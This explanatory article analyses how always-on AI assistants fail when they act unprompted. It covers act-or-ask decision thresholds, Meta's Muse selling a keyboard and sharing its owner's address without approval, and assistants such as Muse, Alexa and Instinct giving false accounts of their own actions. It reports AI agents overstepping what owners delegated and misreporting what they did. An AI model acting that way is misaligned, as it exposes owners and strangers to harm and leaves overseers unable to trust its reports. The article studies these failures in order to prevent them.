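# How ambient AI assistants fail when they act without being asked

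## What ambient assistants do and what counts as a failure

An ambient AI assistant runs continuously, observes a person's messages, accounts, devices or home, and can act without a command for each action. It uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but runs it in a loop instead of stopping after each answer. It can therefore read an email that arrives at three in the morning, infer that a bill is due, and prepare or send the payment before its owner wakes up. Research on such programs goes back to the 1990s, but they became mass-market products in 2026, when Meta released Muse in early September and OpenAI released Dots at the end of that month.

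*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes one pass through the loop roughly as follows. The assistant takes in observations, such as a new message, a camera frame or a stalled task. It uses these and any stored information to estimate things it cannot observe directly: what the person wants, whether they need help now, and whether this is a bad moment to interrupt. It then stays silent, asks a question, assists (offers a suggestion or a draft that the person is free to ignore) or acts, which means using a tool, committing money or changing something in the outside world. Afterwards it registers the result, such as whether the person accepted the suggestion, ignored it or undid the action, and updates its estimate for the next pass. Long-term memory helps with routines and preferences, but the assistant can warn someone about smoke in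 the kitchen without it.

*Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025), a Google research prototype for an augmented-reality headset, shows the steps in a simple form. One model interprets the camera image while a sound classifier measures the noise in the room. A language model then chooses a suggestion, such as a dish from the menu in front of the wearer. Another component chooses how to present it, using an icon if the room is loud or a question the wearer can answer with a nod if their hands are full. The system produces the full answer only after the wearer confirms.

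### Unprompted actions and preset timers

Tang and colleagues call an intervention proactive if the system introduces something its instructions did not already settle (a need to address, a moment to step in, a subgoal, a question, or a commitment to a third party), could have stayed silent or done something else, and chose based on its beliefs about the person's aims and the likely consequences. The system must also aim for some benefit that the person would endorse. An alarm set for seven o'clock is not proactive, because the user's rule fixed both the time and the content. Choosing the wording of an email that somebody asked for is not proactive either. Below, "unprompted action" means an action that the assistant chose to start itself, in this sense.

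OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, has both kinds. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* distinguishes scheduled tasks from a "heartbeat", which wakes the model about every 30 minutes. The heartbeat is also a timer, but it fixes only when the model looks for something to do. In *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, OpenClaw's documentation from January 2026, the default prompt told the model to consider outstanding tasks and check up on its human sometimes during the day, leaving the model to find something worth doing. ClawHub's *Heartbeats*, a guide for OpenClaw users, gives a stricter default that leaves much less room for initiative, even if the interval stays the same. It tells the model to follow a checklist file, not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention.

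The distinction helps with diagnosis. If a preset reminder goes off during a funeral, the person who set it can find the fault in their own rule. But if an assistant chooses that moment to chase an invoice, the fault is somewhere in its estimates, which are harder to inspect.

### What the current products can observe and change

The products differ in their reach, and in how much of it they can use without asking.

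- Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, and works through whichever apps the person connects. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill in forms, negotiate, send email and make purchases, and it makes unprompted suggestions from details it remembers. It checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something.
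- Dots also have their own cloud computers and browsers, and they connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot without an assigned task does background research in a read-only mode, in which it cannot send messages, change the content of apps or control the browser.
- Gemini Spark is Google's background assistant for email and documents. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes it as working in Gmail, Docs and Sheets even when the owner's laptop is closed. Google's wider set of agent features can draft, send and sort email and run tasks on a schedule or when a condition is met.
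- OpenClaw can reach the files, programs and accounts that its owner opens to it. It can also edit the plain-text files that hold its own memory and standing instructions.
- Alexa Plus, Amazon's assistant for Echo speakers and displays, takes in speech and the state of connected devices. It can operate lights, locks and thermostats and place orders.
- Gemini for Home does similar work on Google's speakers and displays, and it also interprets video from home cameras and sends alerts about what it finds there.

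Two kinds of consent govern these powers. An approval is a person's consent to one action before it happens. A standing permission, such as "always allow", is consent given once that also covers later actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), Dots owners write rules for which actions the assistant may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Muse has a monitor, a separate process that watches the assistant's actions and can flag, pause or stop them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that this monitor, called Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the person.

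A read-only mode for idle time does not make unprompted actions with outside effects rare, because an assistant can also act unprompted during an assigned task, when it is able to send messages. Whether an action is unprompted depends on what the instruction covered. Somebody who tells an assistant to sell a bicycle has probably not settled which offer to accept, when to reply or what to tell the buyer, so each of those choices can be an unprompted action.

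### Five failures and the cost of silence

Such assistants fail in five main ways. The examples come from one invented household, in which Ana has connected an assistant to her email, calendar, shopping account, thermostat and front-door lock.

An assistant acts beyond its instructions when it does or accesses more than the person understood they had delegated. Suppose Ana asks for the names of some plumbers who could fix a dripping tap, and the assistant books one for Thursday and sends him the door code. Her settings may well have permitted both steps, since she pressed "always allow" months ago, the first time the assistant needed permission to send a message. It still went beyond her instructions, because she thought she was only asking for names. This standard is vaguer than the permissions in her settings, and people will sometimes dispute it.

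An action is opaque if the affected person cannot find out from the assistant whether it happened, what caused it or how far it extended. For example, the heating goes off overnight, and when Ana's husband asks why, the assistant says the boiler must have a fault, although it lowered the thermostat itself. An action log, a record written by the surrounding software rather than the model, would show him what happened if he had access to it.

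The third failure is the premature conclusion, in which the assistant acts on a reading of the situation that the evidence does not yet support. A campsite emails Ana a price for the school holidays. The assistant infers that the family will be away and cancels that week's groceries, though nobody has booked anything. (The word has a second use in the literature. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, a benchmark for proactive assistants, call an intervention premature if it comes before its useful window. A reminder can arrive too early in that sense even if every inference behind it is correct.)

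Error accumulation happens when later actions build on earlier mistakes and make a failure worse. For example, an assistant misreads a message about a classmate's nut allergy and records that Ana's son has the allergy. Over the next month, it drops several foods from the shopping list, informs the school kitchen and declines a birthday invitation. Each step would be sensible if he had the allergy.

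An irreversible effect is a change that nobody can undo, or that is far harder to undo than it would have been to prevent. Ana's photo storage is nearly full, so the assistant deletes videos it takes to be duplicates and empties the bin. One of those videos was the only copy. Reading data can also be irreversible. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that a person can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card account but cannot take back the transaction history it has already read.

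Most real incidents belong to more than one of these categories. The allergy story starts with a premature conclusion, and the message to the school arguably went beyond Ana's instructions. If the assistant cannot say where the note came from, the episode is opaque too. Irreversibility makes the other four failures harder to repair, but it is not itself a mistake. People want assistants that send email, and a sent email is irreversible. Finer divisions are possible (one classification of 695 recorded incidents used twelve modes), but these five are enough to ask what went wrong in a given case and at which step of the loop.

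The opposite failure is the missed intervention, in which the assistant stays silent when the situation warranted help. For example, a sensor under Ana's dishwasher detects damp two nights in a row. The assistant estimates a one-in-three chance of a leak and doesn't alert her, and the floor warps. Pei and colleagues also count this error, which they call "inaction", but in their tests premature or excessive interventions made up 61% of the responses that human annotators rejected. Missed interventions are harder to notice. As Tang and colleagues observe, a system gets a rejection when it makes a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it cannot tell whether the person needed help. An assistant that learns only from visible reactions will therefore get much more feedback on its false alarms than on its missed interventions.

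False alarms matter because most moments call for no help. The false-alarm rate is the share of those moments in which the assistant raises an alert or acts anyway. If an assistant checks every half hour, 48 times a day, and nothing needs doing, a false-alarm rate of 2% means roughly one needless interruption a day. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, a favourable commentary on Muse and Dots, warns that an assistant that is too forward may annoy people into switching it off, after which it will miss everything.

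### When to act, ask or stay silent

The standard rule for weighing these errors comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described a Microsoft Research program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar with a proposed entry. If it could not determine a time, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing.

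Horvitz distinguished four outcomes, since the program either acts or does not, and the user either wants the service or does not. He assigned each outcome a utility and chose whichever option had the higher expected value. Only two differences between those utilities matter for the choice. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with silence, when the person wants the help. Let C be the cost of acting, again compared with silence, when they do not. If p is the probability that the person wants the help, then acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C more than silence. This is positive exactly when

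p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should act when the probability of being right is above 0.5. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. B already includes whatever harm the person suffers when they need help and get none. With C at 10, raising B from 1 to 10, as with the leak under the dishwasher, lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.5. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, while going without help matters more to someone in a hurry, which lowers it.

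Asking is the third option. Horvitz gave it separate utilities for the case where the user has the goal and the case where they do not. A simpler version charges the same cost a for every question and supposes that the person answers correctly, after which the assistant acts only on a yes. Asking is then worth pB − a. It beats silence when

p > a/B,

and acting without a question beats asking when (1 − p)C < a, that is, when

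p > 1 − a/C.

With B = 1 and a = 0.2, we can compare a serious mistake, such as paying the wrong person, with a minor one, such as adding the wrong item to a shopping list.

| Cost of a wrong action | Stay silent | Ask | Act without asking | Threshold for acting if asking were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.98 | p above 0.98 | 0.91 |
| C = 0.5 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.6 | p above 0.6 | 0.33 |

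For the payment, asking is the right response across almost the whole range. An assistant that is 95% sure should still ask, because asking is worth 0.75 and paying 0.45, though paying would still beat silence. For the shopping list, the range is much narrower, and if C fell to 0.25, asking would never be the best choice. B does not appear in the threshold between asking and acting, so a large benefit is no reason to skip the question. The person still gets the benefit if they answer in time.

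It is hard to say how large *a* is in practice, and seconds are a poor measure of it. Du and Lee had ten people compare a headset assistant that proposed something and waited for confirmation with one that waited for voice commands. The first took 28.5 seconds on average from prompt to final response, and the second took 16.4. Participants still preferred the first, rating it 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and reported far lower mental demand with it. The study is small, and participants received questions one at a time while wearing the device, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to dozens of approval requests a week.

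The rule assumes that B and C are known, but the assistant often has only rough estimates, and part of C may fall on people it does not observe, like the plumber or the school kitchen. Because the rule combines everything into one sum, a large enough estimated benefit could also justify an action nobody had permitted. Tang and colleagues prevent this by having the assistant first discard every action that lacks verified consent or carries more than a small fixed probability of severe harm. It then compares the values of the remaining actions. A person's habit of accepting suggestions does not count as consent. Their model also gives silence a positive value when waiting brings more evidence, whereas the simple rule does not consider acting later.

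The rule also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that when the assistant estimates 0.9, the person wants the help nine times out of ten. Suppose the assistant estimates 0.99 when the true frequency is 0.9. With C = 10, it acts without asking and loses 0.1 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.7. The premature conclusion is the plainest example of this error. The rule can't correct the error because it takes p as given.

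Finally, asking protects users only if they read the question. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. If Ana approves half of all unwanted payments without reading the question, asking is better than staying silent only when the probability that she wants the payment is above 0.87, rather than above 0.2 as before. An assistant that still asks at 0.3 will do harm on average, and each unwanted payment it makes will have her approval on record.

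If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a while, longer if p was high, and then withdrew without acting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system that was changed to act when it got no answer. The system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software agent that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals around the clock, reaching its owner through a Palm handheld. At first, an agent that had asked a question waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then had it act on its own after five minutes without a reply. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another, which had generalised too far from a few examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time,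 correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each postponement did little harm, so a rule that weighs one action at a time would probably have allowed them all. Scerri and colleagues replaced the timeout with planned sequences, in which an agent could ask, postpone the meeting once for longer, and ask again before deciding anything itself.

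## An assistant that arranged a sale its owner had not approved

In late September 2026, Meta's Muse agreed to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer its owner's home address and arranged an evening pickup. The owner, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had let Muse run his listings for a day as an experiment. Robb says he heard nothing about the deal until the buyer had turned up. The evidence consists mainly of screenshots he posted, his account and a few short statements from Meta.

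### The evening of the pickup

Robb asked Muse to handle enquiries about a Logitech MX Keys Mini and entered his building's address as the pickup location. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, and that he chose "Allow Always". The times below come from Muse's later message to him reporting the failure. Constantin's *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describe the screenshot.

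| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Setup | Robb enters the pickup address and chooses "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. |
| Day of the sale | Muse accepts an offer and sends the buyer the address. The buyer says he will try to come that night, between 8 and 10 pm, and will write before he sets off. |
| About 9:15 pm | The buyer reaches the building and sends several messages. Nobody comes down. |
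| 9:27 pm | An automatic reply from Robb's account reads "Yep I'm here!" Robb is out. |
| 9:38 pm | The buyer leaves and gives Robb a negative rating. |
| Late that night | Muse apologises to the buyer from Robb's account, offers another day, and explains to Robb what happened. |

Muse's account, which gives a wait of 23 minutes, has some support, though an assistant's account of its own failure is not the best source for a timeline. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) states that the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes.

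Muse disclosed a home address to sell an inexpensive keyboard, but the exact price is uncertain. NDTV Profit, citing Robb's screenshots, gives the asking price as CA$15. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* reports that Muse agreed to $10. Constantin and the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times give no figure, though Constantin quotes Robb's complaint about a "lowball price". A sale at $10 would fit that complaint, but the figure rests on one weak source.

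### Two permissions that combined into a third

Robb had given Muse an address for pickups and standing permission to answer buyers, which together let it send his home address to any stranger who wrote about the keyboard. By his account, nobody had ever asked him whether he wanted that. He told the Associated Press that Muse gave the buyer the address on request. Someone with no interest in keyboards could probably have got it the same way.

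When Robb went through the records with Meta, he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing the address, so the two permissions had probably merged before any buyer wrote. If so, the earliest chance to catch the problem was the permission screen. If it had shown the full text Muse was going to send, with the street and number filled in, Robb would have seen what "Allow Always" included.

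The permission also covered sending messages in general, while the risk depended on what each message said. "Yes, it's still available", "ten dollars is fine" and a street address all go out through the same send function, so software that checks only whether Muse may send a Marketplace message will treat them alike. In a local sale with payment at the door, accepting an offer is just another message. Buying involves a checkout, where it is easy to require approval. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs a separate approval for every purchase, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. Muse would therefore ask its owner before spending CA$15, but might invite a stranger to the building without asking.

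This gets worse as people connect more services. Suppose someone connects ten sources of information and ten ways of sending it, and approves each one separately. Those 20 decisions allow 100 combinations of source and channel. Most are harmless, and nobody would want to review all 100, but a person who thinks carefully about each of the 20 approvals can easily overlook a harmful combination.

Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* locates the problem in the gap between permission for a task and approval of the actions within it. Permission covers the whole job, such as handling enquiries about a keyboard. Step approval covers one consequential act within the job, such as accepting a price, disclosing an address, or committing the owner to be somewhere at a certain time. Robb gave Muse permission for the task and expected it to ask him before taking steps like these. Delegating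 would be of little use if an assistant treated every step as consequential, but these steps are not hard to identify, since each one either revealed something he could not take back or made a promise to another person in his name.

A more basic problem was that Muse did not know whether Robb would be at home. Even if he had authorised the price, the address and the time frame in advance, the buyer would still have stood outside with nobody to meet him. A friend selling the keyboard for Robb would have texted to ask whether he was in that evening, because the pickup could not work otherwise. Muse acknowledged part of this afterwards. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, it suggested that it should stop automatic replies from claiming Robb was home when it could not verify that.

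### What Meta found and what Robb had expected

Meta's first response was sceptical. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that when Meta had investigated similar reports with users, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. After the review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls".

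Meta's position has considerable merit. People enter a pickup address so that buyers can find the place, and a seller who offers collection has to reveal it to somebody eventually. Robb could have chosen the one-time option but chose the permanent one. Meta also advertises Muse as an agent that negotiates on a person's behalf, so it is not very surprising that it negotiated.

Robb's expectation was reasonable too. He thought that permission to answer enquiries did not include approval for a buyer to come to his building, and that Muse would check before accepting an offer. Meta had said that Muse asks before sensitive actions, and Mint lists sending messages among its examples. Marketplace sellers were also familiar with automatic replies by then. Facebook had introduced Meta AI replies to buyers in March to help with response times (Gülen, 2026, *Facebook adds Meta AI auto-replies to Marketplace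 messages*). A seller who knew that feature could easily have taken "Allow Always" to mean more automatic replies.

Both sides can be right about the facts. Meta's finding concerns the settings, and Robb's complaint concerns what he understood himself to have delegated. Acting beyond instructions, as defined earlier, depends on the owner's understanding, so Muse did act beyond its instructions here even if it stayed within every setting. One might object that this standard is too generous to owners, since anyone can claim after a bad outcome that they had expected a question. That is a fair worry in general. In this case, though, Robb says Meta agreed to make the permission prompt clearer, which would be a strange thing to do if the company thought the old wording had left no room for his reading. (Meta's promise is known only through him.)

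A clearer prompt would have corrected Robb's misunderstanding, but it might not have given him what he wanted, which was for Muse to answer routine questions alone and check with him before agreeing to a deal. Because the only choices were one-time and permanent permission, he would still have had to approve every message himself or let Muse send them all without asking. Afterwards, he told Muse "don't agree to pickup unless you check with me", and Muse agreed. But a rule given in conversation works only if the model remembers it and applies it correctly each time, while the permission software could enforce the rule even when the model made a mistake.

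### A price below the minimum, and a dozen eggs

Robb had set a minimum price for another item he was selling around the same time. Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less, which shows how a rule given to the model can fail. When the Associated Press asked, Meta acknowledged that the agent had made an error but did not elaborate.

The problems with the two listings had different causes and need different fixes, though people retelling the story tend to run them together. With the keyboard, Muse used a permission that Robb had granted without realising how far it went. With the other item, Robb had set an explicit limit and Muse ignored it, which no reading of "Allow Always" makes acceptable. A check outside the model would help with the second problem, but a better permission screen would not. The check would compare any price in an outgoing message with the stored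 minimum and hold the message if the price was too low. It would occasionally misread a message, such as one that quotes a buyer's offer while refusing it, but holding a message delays it by a few minutes, while a wrongly accepted offer could cost $100.

An earlier case involving OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser, falls between them. In a *Washington Post* column of February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. It bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart, for $31.43 with the delivery charges. This resembles the keyboard sale, because the assistant treated the natural next step as part of the task. But OpenAI's rules already required Operator to get confirmation before buying anything, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. An approval requirement therefore depends on how it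 is enforced. If the model decides when a step needs approval, it will fail to ask when it misjudges the step. A payment system that releases money only after the owner taps to approve does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Whether asking every time would help

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask before every message. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, similarly recommends settings that require approval before an agent sends, publishes, buys, deletes or shares anything sensitive. Robb could have granted permission one message at a time, but he turned that option down, presumably because he had switched Muse on to avoid dealing with the messages himself.

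Most people would do the same, because asking before every reply produces so many prompts. A seller with five items, eight interested buyers for each and five replies to each buyer would get 200. Perhaps ten of them would involve an address or an agreed price, and the seller would have to spot those among 190 routine replies, such as confirming that the item is still available or that it comes with a cable.

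Research on older permission systems suggests that many people would miss them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) studied the screens that Android phones then displayed before installing an app. In a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The second result is more relevant to Robb's case, because it concerns people who look at a prompt and still don't know what they are agreeing to.

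Repetition seems to reduce attention quickly. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of whether someone would press "allow", so this is better evidence for how quickly habituation starts than for how many bad requests people would approve because of it.

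Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. When prompts so rarely change what an agent does, people have good reason to stop reading them, and the standing permission starts to look like a sensible way to save time. The figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since an agent that mostly makes sensible requests should mostly get approval.

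The strongest counterevidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, so most people do stop when a warning is rare and names a serious danger. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about security certificates and 70% of Chrome's, and these warnings often appear on harmless sites. Chrome users probably saw the same warning more often, because Firefox by default remembered the exceptions a user had made, but other differences between the two designs may also have contributed to the gap.

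None of these studies tested an assistant that negotiates with strangers, but they all point towards asking rarely and about something specific. For the keyboard, one question would have been enough: "A buyer offers $10 and wants to come between 8 and 10 tonight, which means giving him your home address. Will you be in?" Muse would need to ask this about once per sale. If Robb didn't answer, Muse could safely make no deal, and at worst the CA$15 keyboard would stay unsold for another day. The scheduling agents in Electric Elves had no default as safe as this, because colleagues were sitting in a meeting room while the agents waited for an answer.

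Some protections don't require the assistant to ask its owner anything. Muse could have notified Robb as soon as it agreed to the pickup. The buyer drove 30 minutes, according to TechRadar, so even a notification sent as he left would have given Robb half an hour to cancel. Arntz suggests a public meeting place for sales that an agent manages, which makes a mistaken disclosure much less harmful. Arntz also advises owners to check who can receive information from the agent. "Anyone who messages me" is a far larger group than the people an owner has approved. Removing a standing permission once the item has sold also helps, because permissions often stay in place longer than they are needed.

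### The buyer's side

The buyer had not agreed to any of this. He had no settings to adjust, and he could not reliably tell from the chat which messages a person had written and which came from software. By 9:27 he had been outside for about twelve minutes and, as SMARTmania reports, had sent a photograph of the entrance. The reply was "Yep I'm here!", which would have been good evidence that someone was on the way down if the seller had written it. But it was an automatic reply, sent with no information about where the seller was, and he waited another eleven minutes because of it. Including the drive home, assuming it took as long as the drive there, he lost nearly an hour and a half.

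Robb proposed that automatic replies carry a label reading "Sent By Muse". If the buyer had seen one, he or she might have asked to hear from Robb himself before setting off, or given up sooner. The label would not have kept the address private, and people may learn to ignore labels much as they ignore prompts. But it takes the owner almost no effort, and it helps the buyer, who does not see approval prompts. The apology had the same problem as the earlier messages, because Muse wrote it in Robb's name before Robb knew there was anything to apologise for.

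The consequences for Robb were fairly mild. He and the buyer cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer later returned and bought something else. Robb lives in a building with security, and he told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. He has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he would consider using it again.

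## Assistants that gave false accounts of their own actions

Muse's report on the failed keyboard pickup was roughly accurate. In another dispute from the same month, it gave its owner a false explanation of how it had learned about a private conversation. Meta later conceded the explanation was wrong, but the company and the owner still disagree about what happened.

### Muse and a journalist's messages

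Jason Aten, who writes about technology for *Inc.*, installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for testing new agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. He was texting Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host, about the iPhone 18 Pro and his decision to stick with last year's model. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* dates the notification to 19 September, eleven days after the launch.

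This was well-judged unprompted help, since Aten, a columnist with a deadline, had just been discussing something he could write about. But Aten says he never let Muse read his messages, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering that he explicitly refused it access to them and to his calendar.

Aten asked Muse how it knew. It answered that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed their content to the iPhone app, and that it had no access to his chat history. Aten doubted that notification previews could have supplied so much. On the Mac, he found that Muse's message sync was on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

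That number is probably a position in the database and not a count of copied messages, because a program that copies a database usually records the last row it has processed so that it can resume from there. A program would have reached that row whether it copied Aten's whole history or started with the newest message on the day he installed it. Aten himself said he wasn't sure how many messages the number represented. Still, it is hard to see how Muse could have recorded such a position from notifications alone. The sync record is therefore strong evidence against Muse's explanation, but much weaker evidence about how many messages Muse copied.

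Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied on 30 September that Muse can read Messages only if the user has turned on both the Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets a program read other apps' protected files. The company added that even a software fault could not get around the macOS permission. Muse executive David Singleton acknowledged that Muse had described its access wrongly and had not got the information from notifications. Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse was not in the list of programs that could have it.

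Both sides accept that Muse's explanation was false, but they disagree about whether Aten had ever allowed the access. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* later reported that Meta had described the incident as a bug. That report conflicts with Stone's denial and may be a garbled version of Singleton's admission.

### A developer's test of the macOS block

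Manton Reece, who develops the blogging app Micro.blog, checked part of Meta's claim on his own computer. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) explains that his Mac app, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox, which limits the files many Mac apps can access. He added code that tried to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, which some owners have given Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a dialog asking him to confirm that his app could control Terminal. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission, and that Aten would have noticed such a dialog.

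The test is good evidence that the block works on an ordinary Mac, but weaker evidence that it worked on Aten's, because outsiders don't know which settings were on that day. I'm also less sure that he would have noticed a dialog on a machine he uses to install one agent after another.

Reece tried only two routes. Reuters found a third in November, when it worked with staff of the encrypted messaging app Signal and the AI Now Institute to test whether Muse could read Signal messages without a connector. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that on a Mac it could, using accessibility and screenshot tools that the user had permitted during setup. This route does not need Full Disk Access. In those tests, though, someone had asked Muse to read the messages, while Aten had not asked it to.

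| Possible explanation | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Aten granted Full Disk Access and forgot | macOS blocked Reece's app without it | Why Muse was missing from the list |
| A confusing or faulty screen turned on the connector | The sync was on, though he remembers refusing | How Muse got past the macOS block |
| Muse read the screen | It did so with Signal in Reuters' tests | The position in the Messages database |
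| Aten misread the sync record | A row number does not show how much Muse copied | How Muse knew about the conversation |
| A fault let Muse past the block | Aten's account of his settings would be correct | Why both of Reece's attempts failed |

A forgotten permission is perhaps the most likely of these explanations, because people forget settings more often than operating systems fail to enforce them. But Aten's observation about the list is direct evidence against it, and he made that observation on the machine in question, whereas Reece was testing a different one.

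Outsiders could not settle the matter because the useful evidence was either gone or held by Meta. Reece notes that it is very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. A dated history of permission changes on the Mac would have helped, as would a server record of where the text about the iPhone came from. According to Centrum.cz, Meta had presented an audit trail as one of Muse's protections. If Aten could have opened the entry for the column suggestion and seen its source, he would not have needed to ask Muse.

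### Explanations that were true elsewhere, and a possible false confession

Muse's explanation to Aten, "I saw it in your notifications," was false on Aten's Mac but would have been correct for some other users. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose personal phone showed a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's Signal message. She did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, though Meta maintains that users must opt in. In Reuters' tests, Muse obtained Signal messages through notification permissions on Android, but the same requests failed on an iPhone. The explanation would therefore probably have been true on the employee's phone, but neither owner could have told from the explanation alone whether it was true.

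Muse may also have admitted to things it had not done. UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats* describes how Muse offered to write to a seller for an employee about picking up a coffee table, then said it had drawn on a conversation that probably belonged to someone else. Another employee was chatting about tides and fishing weather when Muse gave him the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never shared banking details with it.

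Meta attributed many of these reports to hallucination, meaning that the model made the details up, and said it had fixed the problem. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. The employee could not tell from Muse's message about the coffee table whether Muse had described a leak that never happened, as Meta's explanation implies, or one user had seen part of another's conversation. Meta's staff use different versions of Muse from the public, so these cases provide little evidence of how often ordinary users see such messages.

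### A light in the bedroom and a login code

In January 2026, an Alexa Plus user reported on Reddit that the assistant had turned on a light without being asked. According to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user*, when the user asked why, Alexa answered that the user had requested it. The user asked for evidence, and Alexa admitted that it could find no such request in its routine logs but still claimed that the conversation history contained one from 8:38 pm.

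The evidence is one user's post, and Alexa might have misheard a television or another person and taken that as the user's command. It is also unclear whether a spoken command would normally appear in a log of routines, which are automations that people set up in advance. But Alexa had just reported finding no record in the one log it cited, which should have made it less confident. It would have been better to say that the light came on at 8:38 and that it could not tell why.

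The third case concerns Instinct, an assistant from a startup of the same name. Business Insider reported that Instinct read a login code from a user's email and later said it had used a saved session. The difference matters for security. With a saved session, the browser is still signed in from an earlier visit, so the assistant uses access that somebody has already set up. A website sends a login code to check that the person signing in owns the account. An assistant that can fetch these codes from the inbox could enter any account that relies on them, including accounts the user never connected to it.

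Someone who believed the story about the saved session would have no reason to reconsider the assistant's access to email. Watching Instinct sign in would have shown that the story was false, but it has no live view of its browser. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* compared it with Muse and Dots and found that only Instinct lacked this feature. The owner's best evidence would probably have been the email containing the code, with a timestamp matching the login.

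### Why the explanations go wrong

When someone asks an assistant why it did something, the language model writes a new answer based on what the surrounding software has supplied, such as the conversation so far, some stored memories and perhaps the results of recent actions. It does not replay the computation that led to the action. If the supplied material includes a note that the column idea came from the Messages connector, the model can repeat this. Without such a note, it will usually give a plausible explanation for that kind of event anyway. Unless the developers have added a check, nothing compares the answer with the action log.

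Ambient assistants are especially prone to giving false accounts of their actions because they often act in one place and answer questions in another. An assistant may collect information in the background on a computer, then be asked about it hours later in a phone app. If the software passes on the information without its source, the model has to guess where it came from. This could be what happened to Aten, whose Mac and iPhone were both running Muse, though Meta has not explained the error in that much detail.

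An assistant's plausible guess about why it acted is also most likely to be wrong when someone asks for an explanation. Suppose that 99 of every 100 times Alexa switches on a light, somebody told it to. "You asked me to" would then be the correct explanation 99% of the time. But people who remember asking rarely want an explanation. The questions come mostly from the remaining case, so that answer would mislead most of the people who ask.

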